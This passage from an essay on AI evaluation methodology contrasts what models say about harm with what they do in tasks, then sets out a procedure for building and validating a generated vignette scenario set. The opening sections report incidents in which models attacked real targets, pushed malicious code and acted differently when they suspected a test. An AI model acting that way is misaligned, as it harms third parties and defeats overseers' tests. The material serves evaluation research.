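The model's answers and actions might have differed because it took the description at face value when answering the direct question, as survey respondents usually do, but acted on its own suspicion that its targets were not real. That suspicion was correct in the replay, which was a simulation. But the model had reasoned the same way in July, when the people were real, and Järviniemi and colleagues found that it often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. They recommend treating harmful conduct as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This is sensible, because a model that concludes on bad grounds that a test is simulated may conclude the same about a real situation.

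Results from newer models are harder to interpret. In Anthropic's recreation of its own most serious incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true. The 30 percent figure overstates the danger if these models would stop in a real system, but understates it if they held back in some of the other runs because they suspected an evaluation. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models also behaved better than Mythos 5 in the investigations of the July incident, but that the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or awareness of the test.

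### How far the comparison with people goes

The replay resembles the human studies because a direct question about harm works like a vignette, and the model's answer was a poor guide to what it did in the middle of a task. A developer who had only asked Mythos 5 whether an attack would hurt somebody would have been reassured, much as a researcher who had only surveyed the German employers would have found no discrimination.

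The gap between what models say and do probably has different causes from the gap in people. In the Cambridge experiment, people in the real version could keep money by letting a stranger receive shocks. A model has no money to keep and no pain to fear. It may still have something like a temptation, because training rewards models for completing tasks, and Anthropic describes the conduct in its incidents as reckless pursuit of the assigned task. This temptation does not depend on real consequences, so a simulated task can reproduce it, although a written question about the task does not. For people, imaginary money often cannot reproduce the temptation of real money. Much of the gap in models may therefore be between answering a question and carrying out a task, whether or not the task is real.

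Models also allow experiments that are impossible with people. A student who has decided whether to shock the mouse cannot return to the room with no memory of the decision, so researchers have to compare different students and hope that the groups are alike. With a model, they can restore the same point in a session, change one sentence and repeat the run many times. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack when it realised that the target was real. In most reruns the attack continued, so the original outcome may have been luck. In a field experiment, researchers see each employer's decision about an applicant only once, so they cannot tell whether the same employer would have decided differently on another occasion.

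Rerunning scenarios does not add new ones, however. Haonan Huang's 1.35 million answers cover only 20 dilemmas, so they are much weaker evidence of how the models would answer other dilemmas than of how they answer these 20.

People know whether their choice is hypothetical because the researcher tells them, and adding detail to a vignette doesn't change that. But a model learns about a simulated office and a real one in the same way, through the text, images and tool outputs it receives. If a test contained exactly what the model would receive at work, the model couldn't tell the test from real work.

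## A procedure for building and validating a generated scenario set

Few developers can recreate a whole workplace for a test, so most will keep using written scenarios for at least some of their testing. The company that wants to know when its assistant should reveal Daniel's illness could build a scenario set as follows. The numbers are examples, and the right ones depend on the budget and on how much harm a wrong conclusion would do.

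### State the claim first

The company should start by writing down the claim it hopes to defend at the end. The claim should be specific enough for a survey to prove it wrong, such as "When employed adults in Britain judge requests about a sick colleague in ordinary workplaces, the colleague's consent changes their judgment more than the risk of infection does." This specifies a population, a range of situations and a comparison between two attribute effects. "Our scenarios measure attitudes to privacy" is too vague to check.

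The sentence does not describe how the assistant behaves. If the company wanted to claim that its assistant will not reveal an illness against the employee's wishes, it would have to observe the assistant in use, and the survey would matter much less.

### Take the settings from real cases

The company asks a few hundred working people to describe the last time somebody wanted to know why a colleague was away. It removes identifying details and picks 100 varied settings, such as a school, a warehouse and a dental practice.

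Some evidence that real cases help comes from a distant field, the generation of faulty computer code. In *RXSynth* (2026), a model working from descriptions alone wrote examples that were shorter and simpler than real bugs, however much the prompts varied. Showing the model real bugs made its output more like them, at least for the one type of bug tested in a controlled comparison.

Real cases do not come in matched versions that differ in only one attribute, so the company can't use them unchanged. *FairFund-Bench* (2026), which tests how language models divide money among people in need, avoids this problem by using invented appeals, written by hand. It bases their causes of need and length on what is typical in 1.29 million real fundraising campaigns. The company can likewise take the place, the people and the level of detail from the reports and invent the rest.

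Every setting must allow all 36 combinations of asker, reason, risk and consent. In a school, the customer becomes a parent. In a warehouse, where nobody can work from home, low risk could mean that Daniel was on holiday until he fell ill. None of the texts mentions a vulnerable colleague, and all of them state that Daniel has flu, so that readers don't guess at something worse when he refuses consent.

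### Write 3,600 texts

The company fixes the 36 combinations before any model generates text, so the models cannot affect which features occur together. Using each combination in 100 settings produces 3,600 texts.

Four models from different developers write 25 settings each. The same model writes all 36 versions of a given setting, because otherwise a difference between a high-risk and a low-risk version might only be a difference between two models' styles. This also means that every model writes every combination of attributes. The model writes a base text first, then changes only the sentences that carry the attributes, and a simple program flags any version that differs elsewhere.

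Using several models to write the scenarios is a precaution against bias. Geng and colleagues also divided 600 dilemmas among three models for this reason, but varying the settings probably adds more variety than using different models.

If answers within a setting correlate at 0.2, the effective sample size for an overall rate is only 3,600 / (1 + 35 × 0.2) = 450. Writing another 3,600 texts in the same settings would raise it to 474, while writing them in 100 new settings would raise it to 900.

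*KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) describes building a system to sort Kinyarwanda-speaking patients' messages by urgency. The specification required a million examples, and a program produced them in 130 seconds by adding different openings and endings to a small stock of phrases. One test set had 17,942 entries built from only nine distinct sentences, too few to support any conclusion. A target should therefore specify the number of settings, which are hard to produce, as well as the number of texts.

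### Check what readers perceive

Generated scenarios need to be checked even when the prompt tells the writing model what to avoid. *RXSynth* revised its prompt for one type of bug to prohibit a particular mistake, but 59 of the 62 invalid examples that followed still contained it.

Programs can do the first round. *The Machine's Internal Clock* (2026), a study of whether language models share human illusions about time, compared paired passages on 15 measures, including length, sentiment and cue words, and tested whether the differences between them explained the choices. The company can compare its high-risk and low-risk texts the same way. It should also look for words that give the answer away, such as "confidential". *When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?* (2026) found that 79 to 91 percent of generated patent texts mentioned the name of a category they might be sorted into, compared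 with 50 percent of real ones.

The company then draws three texts at random from each setting, 300 in all, and gives each text to three people who do not know what the study varies. They say who is asking, for what reason, whether Daniel could have infected anyone, and whether he has agreed. They also answer questions about things that should be the same in every version, such as how ill Daniel is and whether the asker seems trustworthy, because readers often infer facts that the text leaves out. For example, Dafoe and colleagues found that Americans assumed an unnamed democracy was rich.

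Language models can't validate generated scenarios alone. *Automated Generation of Complexity-Validated Decision Scenarios Using Large Language Models* (2026) reports that language models from five developers agreed almost perfectly about how complex 44 generated scenarios were, but cautions that this shows their ratings were consistent, not that they were correct by a human standard.

The company must look at the readers' answers one attribute at a time. Suppose they identify the intended level this often:

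| Attribute | Correct |
|---|---|
| Who asks | 99% |
| Why | 97% |
| Daniel's consent | 98% |
| Risk to others | 70% |

The average is high, at 91 percent, but risk has only two levels, so readers who guessed would be right half the time. Suppose 30 percent of respondents mistake high risk for low, 30 percent make the opposite mistake, and perceived risk adds 10 points to a rating. Average ratings will then rise by 7 points for the high-risk texts and 3 points for the low-risk texts. The estimated effect will be 4 points instead of 10, and the company will wrongly conclude that people hardly care about infection.

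Agreement among raters varies as much in practice. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), people rated an AI system's answers, and their agreement beyond chance was 0.63 for completeness but only 0.12 to 0.27 for relevance, clarity and keeping to the task.

With rare features, the problem is that readers can agree on most texts by chance. Three experts in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) gave the same label 92.6 percent of the time, but their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.067 because nearly every item belonged to one class. Two readers who each report a vulnerable colleague in a random 4 percent of texts would also agree 92 percent of the time (0.96² + 0.04²). The company can learn more by slipping in 20 texts that mention such a colleague and counting how many the readers catch.

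### Work out how many texts are flawed

Suppose the readers find 15 flawed texts among the 300. In some, Daniel's refusal is missing, and in others a colleague has asthma. The estimated flaw rate is 5 percent. The Wilson method, which *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) uses for its small samples, gives a 95 percent interval of 3.1 to 8.1 percent, so probably between about 110 and 290 of the 3,600 texts are flawed.

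Correcting only the 15 flawed texts would leave roughly 165 others uncorrected. The company should instead find out what went wrong, have the models rewrite all the texts that could be affected, and draw a new sample. Even if a sample of 300 had no flaws, about 1 percent of all the texts, or 36, could still be flawed.

The overall rate can also hide a cluster of flaws. Customers who give no reason appear in only about 33 of the 300 texts. If all 15 flaws were in that group, 45 percent of its texts would be bad, and the comparison between customers and managers would be unreliable.

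Whether 5 percent of texts can be flawed depends on the use. If the flawed texts are spread evenly and convey nothing about risk, they shrink a 10-point effect to 9.5, which hardly matters in a survey. In a safety test, they could greatly inflate the failure rate. Suppose the assistant reveals the illness against Daniel's wishes in 1 percent of sound texts, and always reveals it in the 5 percent that accidentally omit his refusal. The measured rate would be 0.95 × 1 + 5, or about 6 percent. Someone should therefore read every text on which the assistant seems to fail.

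### Can language models take the pilot survey?

The company should try out the survey before paying to run it in full. Language models can answer it in minutes at little cost, which makes them a tempting substitute for people.

The best evidence that language models can predict people's choices between scenarios comes from *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026). About 2,900 Americans read pairs of invented life stories, which varied in income, length of life, hardship at work and other features, and chose the life they would prefer for themselves. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 chose between the same pairs before the human results were public. Two people who saw the same pair agreed 61 percent of the time, a correlation of 0.22. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's did, with a correlation of 0.33 when it answered directly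 and 0.36 when it reasoned first.

A model can predict a person's choice more often than another person would agree with it, because the model only needs to identify the story most people prefer. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that in a typical pair of stories, 80 percent of people truly prefer one, but that people behave as if they answered at random 30 percent of the time. About 71 percent then choose the popular story. Two such people agree 0.71² + 0.29² = 59 percent of the time, while a predictor that always names the popular story is right 71 percent of the time. The model seems to predict the popular story well, since the researchers estimate that it identified the majority preference in 86 to 92 percent of pairs.

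A model that predicts the majority's choice doesn't help find the people who disagree. Telling GPT-5.4 a respondent's age, sex and family situation, and even their answers to eight attitude questions, did not meaningfully improve the results. Reasoning made it better at predicting choices but worse at estimating how much people value a longer life relative to income. When it answered directly, its bias towards one position in the pair was also about five times as strong as people's and in the opposite direction. A pilot with this model would have misled researchers about order effects. Abdel Haq and colleagues recommend using model answers to complement human data.

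*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of model results with 156 published experiments. The models reproduced up to 81 percent of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83 percent of the effects that were not significant in people. If a pilot with models finds an effect for almost every attribute, the company can't use it to decide which attributes to drop.

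Interactions are harder to reproduce than main effects. *Recalibrating the Compass* (Peng and Yang, 2025) describes an attempt to replicate media experiments with simulated people, which reproduced 76 percent of the main effects but only 27 percent of the interactions. In the disclosure example, one of the main things the company wants to know is how risk and consent interact.

*AI as Respondent*, by Peng, Aassve and Cavalli, is the comparison closest to the disclosure survey. It gave five models the vignettes from factorial surveys about ideal families in China and the United States. The models got the direction and ranking of the effects broadly right, but their ratings varied much less than people's, and the models missed the differences between men and women.

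Newer and larger models reproduce human answers more closely. Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, measured how much more accurate people judge political headlines to be when the headlines favor their own side. GPT-5.2 reproduced 86 percent of that gap, and a small Llama model reproduced none of it. Hoq and Weninger still conclude that model answers are "not interchangeable with human samples". *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026), which describes a respondent simulator, states that the simulator's answers "must not replace human surveys in consequential decisions".

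*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) adds that when one feature of a scenario changes, a model tends to respond as if the rest of the situation had changed too. People also do this, but the company has no reason to expect people and the model to assume the same changes.

Models are still useful for a first pass. They can catch contradictions, missing attributes and questions that have only one sensible answer, preferably in texts that another model wrote. After that, 30 to 50 people should take the survey, because some faults, such as a survey that takes too long or annoys participants, only show up with people. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) reports a vignette survey that was expected to take 10 to 15 minutes, but formal pilots showed that most people would need 16 to 24. The study also tried making participants spend at least five seconds on each vignette,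 but dropped the rule because the survey took notably longer and people liked it less.

Model answers can also supplement the main survey if the company corrects them against human answers. Suppose a model rates all 3,600 texts, with an average of 52, and people rate a random 600 of the same texts. If the model's ratings of those 600 average 8 points higher than people's, the corrected estimate for the whole set is 44. Hullman and colleagues recommend this kind of calibration for confirmatory research because, under stated assumptions, it removes the model's bias from the estimate. The gain in precision depends on how well the model predicts people's answers, and may be small.

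### Survey people and check their answers

The full survey needs 600 people. Each receives one of the six balanced sets of combinations, presented as six texts from six different settings in random order. This gives one rating per text and 100 per combination. Using different settings should reduce carry-over between near-identical cases. The company can analyse each person's first answer separately to see whether order still matters.

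After giving a rating from 0 to 100, people answer a second question about what the assistant should do. They can choose "tell", "refuse", "neither", or "it depends". People who choose "neither" say what the assistant should do instead, and many may want it to refer the asker to Daniel. People who choose "it depends" say what it depends on, then which way they lean on the facts given, which keeps them from using the option to avoid a hard question. Including "neither" and "it depends" avoids the problem that Bigman and Gray found with the Moral Machine's forced choices.

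Two weeks later, 150 of the respondents answer the same six texts again in a new order. This shows how much of the disagreement comes from differences between people and how much from people changing their own answers. In the study of life stories, people repeated their choice 74 percent of the time after four weeks. If each person has one settled preference and slips at random, even a perfect model of that person would predict their choice correctly only about 85 percent of the time, because 0.85² + 0.15² is roughly 0.74.

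The company can compare part of the survey with a real decision. When the assistant comes into use, each employee chooses what it may reveal about their own absences to managers, colleagues and customers, and whether an infectious illness changes that. The choices of staff who also took the survey provide a behavioural benchmark. This benchmark is imperfect because people may guard their own privacy more closely than Daniel's, but the choices have consequences for them. The company should compare attribute effects and overall rates separately, because a survey can match real choices on one but not the other, as in the Swiss study.

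### Split the data by setting

If the company also wants to train the assistant on these scenarios, it must hold some out for testing. It trains on 80 settings (2,880 texts) and tests on the other 20 (720 texts). Splitting the texts at random would put about 29 versions of each setting in training and 7 in the test, so the assistant would have already seen every test story in another version.

Leaks of this kind raise scores. *Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026) tested models on purchase data in which identical descriptions appeared in both the training and test data. The duplicates inflated accuracy by 0.8 to 8.6 percentage points in all 24 comparisons of models that learned from the words. Stories that share a setting are less alike than exact duplicates, so they could inflate accuracy by a different amount.

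Somebody also has to check that the split worked. In Bayizere's first dataset, a field in one file recorded that every entry in one test set used a phrase that also appeared in training, but nobody read that field until later.

The 80:20 ratio is a convention, and *PRAISE* (2026) notes that there is no consensus on the proportions. Having only 20 test settings limits precision. With a within-setting correlation of 0.2, the 720 test texts give only as much precision as 90 independent texts. If training is cheap, the company can train five times, holding back a different 20 settings each time, so that each of the 100 settings is used for testing once.

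### Minimum checks for each use

A developer who cannot complete every step can choose among them based on how the scenario set will be used. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) similarly bases the validation needed for model-written survey answers on how they will be used.

| Use | Minimum checks | What can wait |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting values | People confirm each attribute; the sample fits the population in the claim; "neither" and "it depends" are available; order is random; some items repeat | Comparison with conduct, unless the claim is about conduct |
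| Training | People review the example answers; a search for giveaway words; a test in unseen settings and in a different format | Perfect balance of attributes |
| Testing | No test setting occurs in training; wording and option order vary; a person reads every apparent failure; some cases run as full tasks with tools | A survey of the public, if the company has already settled the rule |

Anthropic's experiments with advice conversations suggest that the example answers deserve the most attention when a scenario set is used for training. When the set is used for testing, it is essential to run some cases as real tasks, because Mythos 5's statements about harm were a poor predictor of its actions.

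Some of these steps are better supported than others. Mathematical arguments support fixing the combinations first, counting settings and calculating the audit interval. Experiments support random order, the extra answer options and the check for unintended inferences. Field studies give good reason to compare answers with real decisions, but little guidance on how many comparisons are enough. The 100 settings, the four writing models, the two-week gap and whether to accept a 5 percent flaw rate are matters of judgment. Nobody has tested the whole procedure against one that uses fewer resources.

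### What to report

Researchers already have checklists for vignette studies. *Development of GROVE* (Hillen, Visser and colleagues, 2025) sets out six criteria for vignette experiments in healthcare and suggests that researchers in other fields can consider them too. The criteria cover why the researchers chose vignettes, how they developed and piloted them, what they kept constant, whether participants perceived the manipulation, how realistic the vignettes seemed, and whether others can obtain them.

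For choice experiments, *A reporting checklist for discrete choice experiments in health* (Ride, Goranitis and colleagues) calls for reporting the full list of attributes and levels, any option to choose neither alternative, what the researchers randomised, and whether the pilot changed the survey. According to the University of Melbourne's *Publication of the DIRECT checklist*, 45 experts helped refine the checklist. *A consensus-based transparency checklist* (Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues, 2019) is a more general checklist for social and behavioural research.

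The best-known documentation format for AI datasets is the datasheet, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018. It records why a dataset exists, what it contains, how its makers collected and cleaned it, what it is suitable for, and who maintains it. A company with a generated scenario set needs a datasheet to document the training data and a vignette checklist to document whether readers noticed Daniel's refusal, because neither covers both.

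For generated text, the company should also publish the prompts, the number of texts it discarded and why, and the exact version of each model with the dates of use. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends recording versions and dates because providers update their models without announcing it. Each text should come with a record of its setting, its combination and the model that wrote it. The *RXSynth* researchers kept such records, and an audit of them showed that 82 of the published examples were based on two real bugs the researchers had left out of their reference set.
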